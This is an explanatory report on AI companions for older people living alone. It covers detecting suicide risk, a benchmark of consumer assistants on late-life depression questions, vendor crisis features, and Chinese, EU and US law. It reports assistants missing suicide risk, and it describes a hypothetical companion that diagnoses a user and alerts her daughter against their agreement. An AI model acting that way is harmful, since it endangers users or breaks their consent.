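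Checklists have the same problem. The Nurses' Global Assessment of Suicide Risk gives one point for widowhood, one for social withdrawal and three for a recent loss. A woman who lost her husband this year and has stopped going out therefore scores 5, which counts as moderate risk, even if she has never mentioned death. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) used the checklist on transcripts from a crisis service for young people. They note that it measures risk factors, not a particular person's probability of dying by suicide. Widowhood is very rare among 16-year-olds but common among companion users, so a companion that added up these points would flag many of its users as at risk.

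A remark is more worrying if it is new for that person, if it comes with other changes, or if it has no ordinary explanation. Someone may give her granddaughter the piano because she is moving to a flat, but someone who gives away a cat she adores and won't say why may be at risk. A companion usually can't tell these cases apart from the remark alone, so it has to ask. If the answer suggests thoughts of death, it should ask about suicide in plain words. Research has generally found that asking doesn't put the idea in someone's head, though designers may fear that it will.

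Feeling like a burden also makes people turn down help. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, says in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) that people who are seriously thinking about suicide believe others would be better off without them. If the companion offers to ring Anna and Ruth says "don't bother her", Ruth may just know that Anna is at work, or she may mean that she isn't worth the trouble. The companion can ask which she means. It can also suggest a nurse or a helpline, since Ruth may feel less of a nuisance to someone whose job is to take such calls than to her daughter.

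### "There's no point cooking for one"

Suppose Ruth says this to her companion at half past six one evening. She has agreed to conversation, memory, and an alert to Anna if she is in danger, but not to mood scoring.

The companion would do too little if it agreed that cooking can be a chore and offered a recipe for a quick omelette. This sounds friendly, and it's fine if Ruth only meant the washing-up. But it treats her remark as a request for recipes and closes the subject, so if she has hardly eaten since Sunday, she has no easy way to say so.

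At the other extreme, the companion could say, "I'm worried that you may be depressed. I've let Anna know, and here is the number of a suicide helpline." It has diagnosed an illness from six words and broken its agreement with Ruth, because not wanting to cook doesn't mean she is in danger. Anna will ring in alarm, and Ruth will say that she is all right. The call will be unpleasant for both of them, and Ruth will learn not to tell the companion when she doesn't feel like cooking.

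A better response would be, "Some nights it's hardly worth getting the pans out. Is it the cooking you've gone off, or eating on your own?" The companion should then wait longer than software usually does, because she may need time to answer. What it does next depends on what she says.

If an older woman says she isn't cooking because of the washing-up, the companion can suggest something simple, like an omelette. If she says that her husband always did the potatoes, she is probably missing him, and the companion can ask what else he cooked. It doesn't need to solve anything. It might mention the lunch club later, but not straight away.

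If Ruth says that she can't face food, the companion should ask how long this has gone on and what she has eaten and drunk. It can explain that illness, a medicine or low mood can each take away appetite, and offer to help her ring the surgery. It could also offer to send Anna a message asking her to phone, and read it to Ruth before sending it. If Ruth has drunk almost nothing or seems suddenly confused, she needs medical help the same day or sooner, whatever her mood. *Large language models for late-life depression* points out that severe self-neglect or refusing food and fluids can be an immediate danger even when the person has no plan to die.

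She might instead say that it wouldn't matter if she didn't wake up tomorrow. The companion should then ask, "Are you thinking about ending your life?" If she says no, and that she is only tired and has had a good, long life, there may be no emergency. A wish not to wake up still deserves prompt attention from a doctor or nurse, and the companion should offer to arrange it rather than wait for her next appointment. If she says yes, it should ask whether she might act on it tonight, tell her it is contacting Anna as they agreed, and keep talking to her. If she might act soon, it should also call for emergency help. It should also ask her to put distance between herself and anything she could use to hurt herself, and try to make sure someone comes to stay with her.

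Asking is a good default because, if Ruth was only tired of washing up, she has just had one extra question to answer. Repeated questions can still become tiresome. If she grumbles about cooking every evening, the companion should remember what she said the day before and not ask again unless something has changed.

### How well general-purpose assistants answer

A widow without a council companion may take the same worries to ChatGPT. *Large language models for late-life depression*, published in September 2026, tested how well three consumer assistants respond: GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google's Gemini, and Seed2.0 Pro in Doubao, made by the Chinese company ByteDance. The researchers wrote 90 questions, 60 as if from an older person and 30 as if from a relative or other carer. A third of the questions were low-risk, a third moderate-risk and a third high-risk, meaning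 the person needed an immediate emergency or crisis assessment. Topics included loneliness, medicines, sudden confusion and suicide.

Each assistant answered each question in a new conversation in July 2026. Two psychiatrists, who didn't know which assistant had written each answer, rated the answers against a standard that an expert panel had set beforehand. A third psychiatrist settled important disagreements. An answer was acceptable only if it was accurate and safe, recommended help that was urgent enough, and recognised every warning sign and age-related factor that affected what the person should do.

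| Result | ChatGPT | Gemini | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, all 90 questions | 79% | 72% | 60% |
| Acceptable answers, 30 high-risk questions | 63% | 50% | 37% |
| Too little urgency, high-risk questions | 17% | 27% | 37% |
| Far too little urgency, high-risk questions | 7% | 13% | 23% |
| Major safety error, high-risk questions | 13% | 20% | 33% |
| Every part of a complete crisis response | 40% | 27% | 13% |
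| Consistent advice when asked again | 90% | 83% | 73% |

Even ChatGPT, the best of the three chatbots, gave an unacceptable answer to 11 of the 30 most dangerous questions. The most common major error was failing to recognise suicide risk or respond to it strongly enough. With only 30 questions, the percentages are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT's 63% rate of acceptable answers runs from about 46% to 78%. Its lead over Gemini across all 90 questions could be due to chance.

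The assistants also recommended help that was too urgent, in 7, 8 and 10 answers respectively. All of these answers were to the 60 lower-risk questions, because the high-risk questions already called for the most urgent help. Across those 60 lower-risk questions, ChatGPT's advice was too urgent seven times and not urgent enough four times. Making it recommend more urgent help in general would correct some of the dangerous answers, but would also send more people to hospital unnecessarily.

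The psychiatrists checked whether the crisis answers did five things: recognise the danger, recommend immediate help, say that the person shouldn't be alone, advise involving someone they trust, and advise keeping means of self-harm out of reach. The assistants most often left out the last three, which is a serious gap for people who live alone. Fourteen of the high-risk questions came from carers. ChatGPT recommended emergency help in 93% of its answers to them but told the carer to stay with the person in only 79%. A carer who followed an incomplete answer might call for help and then leave the person alone.

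The researchers also asked 30 of the questions again several days later. In 10 to 27% of cases, depending on the assistant, the new advice differed enough to change what someone might do. The new advice contradicted the earlier advice once for Gemini and twice for Doubao.

The benchmark tested written answers to single questions that already contained the relevant facts. It did not test whether an assistant would notice danger in a long conversation about everyday things. That is harder because the signs are scattered and nobody has asked for advice, although it helps that the assistant can ask Ruth what she means, whereas the researchers sent no follow-up messages. All the questions were in English, which may have put Doubao at a disadvantage, and the researchers used paid versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. Newer models may well do better, but a buyer should ask for results on the high-risk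 questions alone, since a good average can hide the most serious failures.

In May 2026 OpenAI reported on "safety summaries", which carry signs of risk from earlier conversations into later ones. In its own tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, which was also in the benchmark, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The benchmark couldn't have measured this effect, because the researchers turned memory off where they could and began a new conversation for every question.

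### What the makers of assistants do about distress

OpenAI has gone furthest towards alerting other people. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched in May, that lets an adult name one other adult as a contact, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a brief message that says self-harm came up and encourages them to check in, but gives no details of the chat.

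This is a good model for alerting a contact agreed on in advance. Both people have consented, the user hears about the alert before it goes out, and a human reviews what the software flags. But an hour is too long if someone is about to act, and OpenAI presents the feature as an addition to crisis services, not a substitute. Human reviewers also make mistakes. Thomas and colleagues cite a study of predicting suicide plans in which clinicians found 53% of the cases and were right about 70% of the people they flagged. GPT-4, now an old model, found 62% and was right about 60% of those it flagged. A human check may therefore prevent some false alarms but miss more people who are at risk.

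A bigger problem is that many older users won't have the feature when they need it. When a producer at NPR set up ChatGPT for the first time in September 2026, she saw no mention of Trusted Contact. She then asked about it, and the chatbot's voice mode first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work in voice mode, which is how someone with poor sight or stiff fingers is most likely to use ChatGPT. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before any emergency. People with experience of suicidal thoughts told the psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues in focus groups that they wanted to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. A relative who helps an older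 person set up ChatGPT could go through the settings with them at the same time.

Anthropic leaves the decision to seek help with the user. *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that a detection system separate from Anthropic's assistant, Claude, can display a banner with helplines and a tool for writing a safety plan, a short personal guide to getting through bad moments. The user can dismiss the banner for about two hours. Anthropic sends no conversations to the helplines. It says it would rather offer help that isn't needed than miss someone, which is reasonable for a banner because an unneeded one is only briefly irritating. Anthropic also has the system flag fiction about suicide, so a retired teacher discussing *Anna Karenina* might see the banner. If someone else reports a concern about a user, Anthropic has an internal procedure for judging how specific and imminent the risk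 is.

Google takes a similar approach. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a panel in Gemini that lets the user call, text or chat with a crisis line in one touch and stays on screen for the rest of the conversation. *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*, from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, reports that the bioethicist Guadalupe Hayes-Mota responded by asking who makes the decision when a crisis appears, and how. Buyers of companions should ask the same thing. Neither Google nor Anthropic describes messaging a relative as part of these features, so families shouldn't assume that either assistant would warn them.

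AI companies mostly involve the police over threats to other people. In August 2025 OpenAI said it might report an imminent threat to others to the police, but was not reporting self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. *You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026) says that Anthropic reported a chat in which a woman allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a Florida sheriff's office, and that deputies arrested her at home. Families caring for someone whose dementia makes them say violent things should know that a company may act on such remarks.

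Most of the outside evidence on alerts comes from accounts for teenagers. Trusted Contact builds on ChatGPT's alerts to parents, which the American non-profit Common Sense Media tested in 2026. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that researchers set up more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent received an alert. In another part of the assessment, 450 prompts produced two alerts, although psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

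OpenAI disputes the findings, saying that much of the testing came before the full launch of its family controls and that linking two accounts can take several hours. Common Sense Media replies that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours. A prompt that calls for a helpline number doesn't always justify telling a parent, so two alerts for 251 prompts doesn't mean the system missed 99% of the cases that warranted one. The alerts also seemed to depend partly on an account's history, and a tester's new account has none. But a person who first confides in an assistant during a crisis has no history either. Until someone tests Trusted Contact with older adults, families should treat it as a possible extra warning and keep phoning as often as before.

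Common Sense Media has also tested Claude from a teenager's point of view. It found that Claude provides crisis resources when users signal self-harm, but does not reliably judge when to listen, when to inform and when to refer someone to other help. Responding to Ruth's remark about cooking requires that judgement.

### Wrong alarms and missed ones

If an AI companion doesn't alert anyone when a user is suicidal, the user may die. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, and later died by suicide. Nobody can know whether an alert would have saved her, but without one her parents had no chance to try. An older person who lives alone may have even fewer people who could notice the danger themselves.

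The harm from a wrong alarm is less visible but can last for years. If police knock on Ruth's door at night because of a misunderstood remark, she may be frightened, fall on her way to the door, or have to explain herself to the neighbours. Anna, who has driven three hours, may decide that her mother can't live alone any more. If Ruth then gives up her flat, she is unlikely to get it back when everyone realises the mistake. She and any friends who hear the story may also stop telling their companions anything, so a companion may later miss someone who does need help.

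A simple calculation shows how certain a system should be before it acts. Let *p* be the probability that the person is in danger, *B* the good that a response does if she is, and *H* the harm it does if she isn't. The response is worth making if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, that is, if:

*p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*)

Suppose a friendly phone call does 20 units of good to someone in danger and 1 unit of harm to someone who isn't. The call is worth making if the probability of danger is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. Suppose a police visit does 30 units of good beyond what the call would have done, but 20 units of harm if the person isn't in danger. The visit is worth making only if the probability is above 40%. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be guesses, but the calculation shows why weak evidence can justify a question or a call without justifying a police visit.

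*B* is only the benefit that the more intrusive response adds to the milder one, not the whole value of a life, so the chance of saving a life doesn't justify an unlimited number of false alarms. If a neighbour with a key can be there in five minutes, sending the police may add very little. But if Ruth says she is about to kill herself and nobody else can reach her quickly, the police may save her life when a milder response would not, and the system should call for help even if she objects.

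A council can make mistakes less harmful by sending someone Ruth knows whenever there is time, and by asking for a mental health crisis team instead of the police where one exists. Whoever goes should know what she said, because "there's no point cooking for one" prepares a visitor far better than "high risk". Afterwards, someone should tell Ruth what set off the alarm, apologise if it was wrong, and ask whether she wants to change the agreement.

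### Rescues credited to check-in calls

In 2024, Naver's check-in service phoned Chung Yun-hee, a 77-year-old South Korean woman, while she was vomiting and had severe abdominal pain. She managed only a few words before ending the call. The system alerted a social worker, who arranged help, and surgeons operated on her for an acute hernia. ICT&health reports the case under a headline crediting AI with saving lives.

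The call may well have saved Chung's life. The report shows that the whole process can work, from a few strained words to a social worker who acts on them, but one rescue can't show how often it works. It doesn't show how many calls failed to raise an alert for someone in trouble, or how many alerts sent a social worker to someone who was fine. It also doesn't show what would have happened without the call. Chung might have rung for an ambulance herself ten minutes later, or she might have collapsed. Rescues are also much more likely to reach journalists than calls that missed something.

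Her case is even weaker evidence about detecting depression. Her severe pain came on suddenly and cut a conversation short, which is unusual enough for software to notice, but a depressed man may answer every question politely for months.

A council can learn more from its own records than from rescue stories. For every alert, staff should record what the person said, how long it took someone to reach them, what that person found, and whether a relative or neighbour already knew. They should also check what was said in the last few calls before every suicide attempt, emergency admission or unexpected death for which the system raised no alert.

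## Checking what the law requires

Even if a council and Ruth agree on what her companion may notice and whom it may tell, the law may forbid part of the plan or require more. China regulates the emotional relationship between a person and a machine. The European Union regulates emotion-reading software and health data. American states mostly regulate how a chatbot responds when someone mentions suicide, while federal law determines when a mood detector becomes a medical device.

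### Which companions the rules cover

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. Five government bodies issued them, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, translates the full text. The Measures cover services that imitate a natural person's personality, way of thinking and communication style to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, teaching and research, unless these involve such interaction.

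China's rules would clearly cover a doll like Hyodol if its maker sold it there. They probably wouldn't cover PARO, because it imitates a seal. Check-in calls are harder to classify. A call that only checks whether Ruth has eaten looks like a tool, but one that follows up on her sore knee and comforts her looks more like a relationship. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a test that Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on China's cybersecurity standards committee, proposed while the rules were still in draft. Software would count as emotionally interactive if it met two of three conditions: it recognises the user's emotions, it changes its replies in response to them, and it has a structured empathetic style. Under that test, adding mood detection could bring a plain check-in call within the rules.

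General-purpose assistants are an unsettled case. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* reports that Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest AI apps, shut down the personas that users had built but kept their ordinary assistants running. A widower who confides in an ordinary assistant every night may be as attached to it as he would be to a persona.

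New York's law on AI companions has applied since 5 November 2025. According to *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), it covers systems that remember the user, raise emotional matters on their own initiative, and keep up a continuing dialogue. California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship. It excludes voice assistants in household devices that neither maintain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. A basic smart speaker is therefore not covered, but ElliQ, which brings up a user's stomach ache from the week before, probably is.

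The EU's AI Act has no category for companions, so the duties there depend on what the software does.

### What China requires for older users

Providers must collect every user's age and the name of a guardian or emergency contact at registration. The December draft required a contact only for minors and older people. The final rule avoids singling out older people, but it makes no provision for people who have nobody to name, and they are among the most likely to use an AI companion.

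Article 15 requires providers to guide older users in healthy use of the service, display safety risks prominently, respond promptly to their questions and requests for help, and protect their legal rights. These duties are vague, and none requires a provider to score an older person's mood or tell the family how the person is doing. Before launch, a provider must also assess its service and file a report with the provincial regulator. The report must cover the service's protections for older users and how it recognises and handles a crisis.

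The crisis duties have two levels. If a provider finds a user in extreme emotional distress, it must promptly offer calming words and encourage her to seek help. If the user clearly shows that she is about to harm herself, the provider must intervene and contact her guardian or emergency contact. It must do the same if she has suffered, or is about to suffer, a heavy financial loss. A woman who tells her companion that she is moving her savings to a "safe account" for a caller who says he is from the bank could set off an alert, but Ruth's remark about cooking for one would not.

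The draft also required a human to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum, who objected that a stranger suddenly appearing in what seemed a private conversation could make things worse. The final text requires help but lets the provider decide what form it takes.

The Measures bar providers from flattering users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Providers also may not aim to replace social contact. When they notice signs of overdependence, they must remind the user conspicuously that the replies come from AI. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists a reminder after every two hours of continuous use as another duty towards dependent users, but in the translated text this duty applies to all users.

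Neither reminder will help an isolated older person much. The two-hour reminder won't appear during a 90-second phone call, and a woman who relies on her doll because nobody visits usually already knows it is a machine. The rules on ending a conversation or closing the service may help her more. A provider must end the conversation when she asks, including by voice, and may not keep talking to stop her from leaving. It must also give notice before closing the service, although the Measures set no minimum period. Users of the Doubao and Qwen personas got about ten days' notice.

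### The ban on simulated relatives

In December 2025, the CAC published a draft that barred providers from simulating an older user's relatives or other people with a specific relationship to the user (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025). The final text dropped this ban. It bars virtual relatives and partners only for minors, and its article on older users mentions neither. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), which compares Chinese and American rules, confirms the deletion. An adult of any age in China may therefore have a simulated grandchild. Commentary from early 2026 still describes the ban, so a buyer who relies on it will wrongly believe that it applies to older users.

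The best legal argument for the ban is that it helps prevent fraud. Someone with failing memory may give money away because a voice sounds like her son's. A general rule against manipulation helps only after somebody has proved the manipulation, but an inspector can enforce a flat ban just by looking at the product.

But the draft's wording was too broad for that purpose. It could cover both a copy of a real daughter's voice and a doll that plays a generic grandchild, although the copy is far more useful to a thief. The ban also depended on age alone. 董 and 汪 criticise the Measures for sorting users by age, because this leaves out younger people with disabilities or fragile mental health. It can also be too strict, since the ban would have denied a mentally capable 80-year-old a choice that a confused 50-year-old kept. The ethical objections to simulating family members would not justify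 that difference either.

A narrower rule that banned imitating an identifiable living person without their permission would address most of the fraud and still allow Hyodol. China may be moving toward such a rule. The law firm Han Kun describes separate draft rules on digital humans that would require a person's specific consent before anyone builds a likeness from their sensitive data, and would regulate the use of dead people's likenesses.

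Even though the ban was deleted, companies removed some personas in July that imitated dead relatives or partners, and Just Security reports that users are mourning them. The companies went further than the text required, perhaps because closing a whole feature was safer than judging each persona.

### Disclosure, dependence and suicide elsewhere

The table compares the duties that apply to an adult's companion.

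| | China | New York | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people it is AI | Always | At the start, then every three hours | If a reasonable person could be misled | Unless it is obvious |
| Preventing dependence | Ban on inducing it, plus warnings | No duty | No duty | No specific duty |
| Talk of suicide | Intervene and contact the named person | Detect it and refer the user to crisis services | Refer the user to crisis services and publish the procedure | No specific duty |
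| Enforcement | Fines up to 200,000 yuan; suspension | Up to $15,000 a day, through the attorney general | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | For breaches of disclosure duties, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

China's highest fine is about $30,000, the same as two days of fines at New York's maximum rate. The power to suspend a service matters much more to a company than the fine.

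Two more American laws, in Oregon and Washington, take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Just Security, they also focus on suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation, and their rules against manipulative tactics protect only minors. Washington's Medicaid programme pays for ElliQ, so agencies there should ask its maker now how it will comply. From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

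The EU has required AI to be disclosed since 2 August 2026. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has also banned systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It might well cover a companion that told a confused widow it would die unless she bought the expensive subscription, but her merely preferring a companion to a lunch club would not be enough.

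### When software infers a mood

The AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes the sound of a voice. Software that estimates sadness from Ruth's pauses and pitch therefore counts. A program that reads only a transcript of her words generally doesn't, even if it reaches the same conclusion. The European Commission's guidelines treat software that detects depression at work as banned emotion recognition, so a company would take a risk by arguing that its detector is exempt because depression is an illness rather than a passing emotion.

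The Act bans emotion recognition outright only in workplaces and schools, with an exception for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover Ruth in her own sitting room, but that room is her home-care aide's workplace. If the companion also scores the aide's voice, the company or the council could be breaking the ban.

Elsewhere, emotion recognition is legal but high-risk. Whoever uses it, such as a council, must tell people it is operating. The heavier duties, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems like this one, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until then, a council can write the same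 duties into its contract.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies to depression detection, whether the software uses a user's voice or words. Data that reveals someone's mental health is health data, which organisations may process only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that information that allows someone to deduce a sensitive fact gets the same protection as the fact itself. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the protection doesn't depend on whether the revealed information is correct, so a company's depression flags are covered even if most of them are wrong.

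A council needs to take extra care when it relies on consent. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and according to the law's preamble, this is unlikely when a public authority has power over the person. If Ruth has to accept mood scoring to get a companion, her consent may be invalid.

In the United States, protection depends more on who holds the data. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to insurers, most health care providers and their contractors, but not to most companies that sell directly to consumers. Washington State's My Health My Data Act fills some of the gap. It covers health information that a company infers from other data and requires separate consent for sharing. However, it exempts government agencies and contractors that process data for them, so a companion Ruth buys herself could come under stricter consent rules than one a state programme gives her.

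### Therapy and medical devices

Illinois restricted AI therapy in August 2025. Nobody may offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, and the professional may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. Each violation can bring a $10,000 fine. The law doesn't cover ordinary companionship, or self-help material that makes no claim to be therapy. But a seller who advertises a companion as treatment for lonely or depressed people could fall under the ban, and a therapist who uses the companion's mood scores with clients risks violating the law even if the scores are accurate.

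Under federal law, software becomes a medical device when its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent from labels, advertising and other evidence, so the same code can be a wellness product or a device. A maker that says its companion "helps you keep up with friends" is making a wellness claim, but one that says it "detects early signs of depression" is making a claim about a disease and generally needs FDA clearance or authorisation before selling the product. The agency loosened its wellness guidance in January 2026, but not for products marketed as diagnosing an illness.

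Two possible ways to avoid the FDA's rules are narrower than sellers may hope. Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions, but only if it advises health professionals and doesn't analyse signals or patterns from a sensor. Software that scores a person's voice for depression and sends the result to their daughter meets neither condition. The FDA also chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk programs, such as symptom checklists that suggest when to see a doctor. This policy could cover a companion that reads out a questionnaire, but is unlikely to cover one that listens for depression in the background.

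If a brochure promises "wellbeing insights" but the sales team tells councils that the product finds depression, the FDA can consider the sales team's claims when it decides the product's intended use. A buyer should ask for the intended use in writing. If the seller won't include depression, the buyer shouldn't treat the product's score as evidence of depression.

### Duties to notice and duties not to look

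A company in New York can face daily penalties if it has no procedure for detecting suicidal remarks. 辛 points out that neither New York's law nor California's adds privacy protection for the conversations a company checks. A cautious company will therefore conclude that missing a suicidal remark is a greater risk to it than monitoring users too closely.

A single sentence in China's Measures requires providers to identify the dangers that users face while protecting their privacy, but the Measures don't explain how to do both. The draft had required providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were. The final text drops that requirement, but providers must still respond to extreme distress and overdependence, which they can hardly do without looking for them. The state news agency Xinhua (2026) summarised the rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress.

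董 and 汪 propose that providers go further and test users' mental state, using questionnaires and behavioural signs, before opening the most immersive features and again when behaviour changes markedly. Because the data would be very sensitive, they would forbid its use for pricing and let users appeal to a human. Even so, providers would be screening people who came for company, and some of the results would be false alarms. Xin Yanyan, who wrote the comparison of Chinese and American rules, says in *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026) that the balance between users' autonomy and necessary protection will have to be worked out continually in practice.

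Much of the conflict disappears if a company separates what a person says from what software infers about her. New York's law covers suicidal thoughts that the user expresses, as does California's duty to refer her to help. China requires a company to contact someone once the danger is clearly shown. A program can check each remark for talk of suicide and respond without keeping a running score. None of these laws requires a company to measure the pauses in Ruth's speech. If she only hints at suicidal thoughts, the companion can ask what she means.

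European law favours the same approach, since the GDPR lets companies process only the data they need for their purpose. It also has an exception for saving a life, but for health data this applies only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent. If Ruth is conscious and says no, the company will need some other legal ground for telling Anna. It is much safer to get Ruth's explicit agreement to emergency alerts when the service begins.

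### One phone companion in three places

Suppose a company offers an AI companion that phones Ruth twice a week, remembers their conversations and estimates her mood from her voice. Whenever that estimate drops, the companion emails her daughter Anna.

In China, the memory and the comforting talk would probably bring the service under the Measures. Ruth could name Anna as her emergency contact, but that wouldn't authorise the emails, because a low score is not a clear sign of danger and the company may not pass on Ruth's conversation data without her express consent or a legal basis. China's general privacy law also requires separate consent for sensitive data such as health information. If the company presents the score as a health service, the health authorities' rules also apply.

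In the EU, Ruth must give explicit consent to the score and to the emails, and she must be able to withdraw consent as easily as she gave it. The council has to tell her that the software reads emotion from her voice, and it should assess the privacy risks before it starts using the software. The duties for high-risk AI systems apply from December 2027. If the company intends the score to detect depression, the software is probably also a medical device under EU law, and an independent body would normally have to assess it before sale.

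In the United States, the company needs Ruth's consent before it phones her, because federal rules classify AI voices as artificial. In New York and California, it must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal remarks. California generally requires everyone on a confidential call to agree to a recording. No federal privacy law prohibits the emails if Ruth bought the service herself, though the company has to keep its own privacy promises. What the company claims the score shows matters most, because an email saying that Ruth "seemed quieter this week" might pass as wellness, but one that warns of possible depression suggests that the product is a medical device. In Illinois, a therapist couldn't use either version to read a client's state of mind.

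The company could avoid most of these problems by dropping the voice score and letting Ruth approve a short message to Anna after each call. The company would no longer be recognising emotion from Ruth's voice or claiming to detect an illness, and Anna would receive only what her mother had chosen to send. The companion would still have to say that it is a machine and respond properly if Ruth spoke of suicide. In China, the company would also need the name of somebody to contact.
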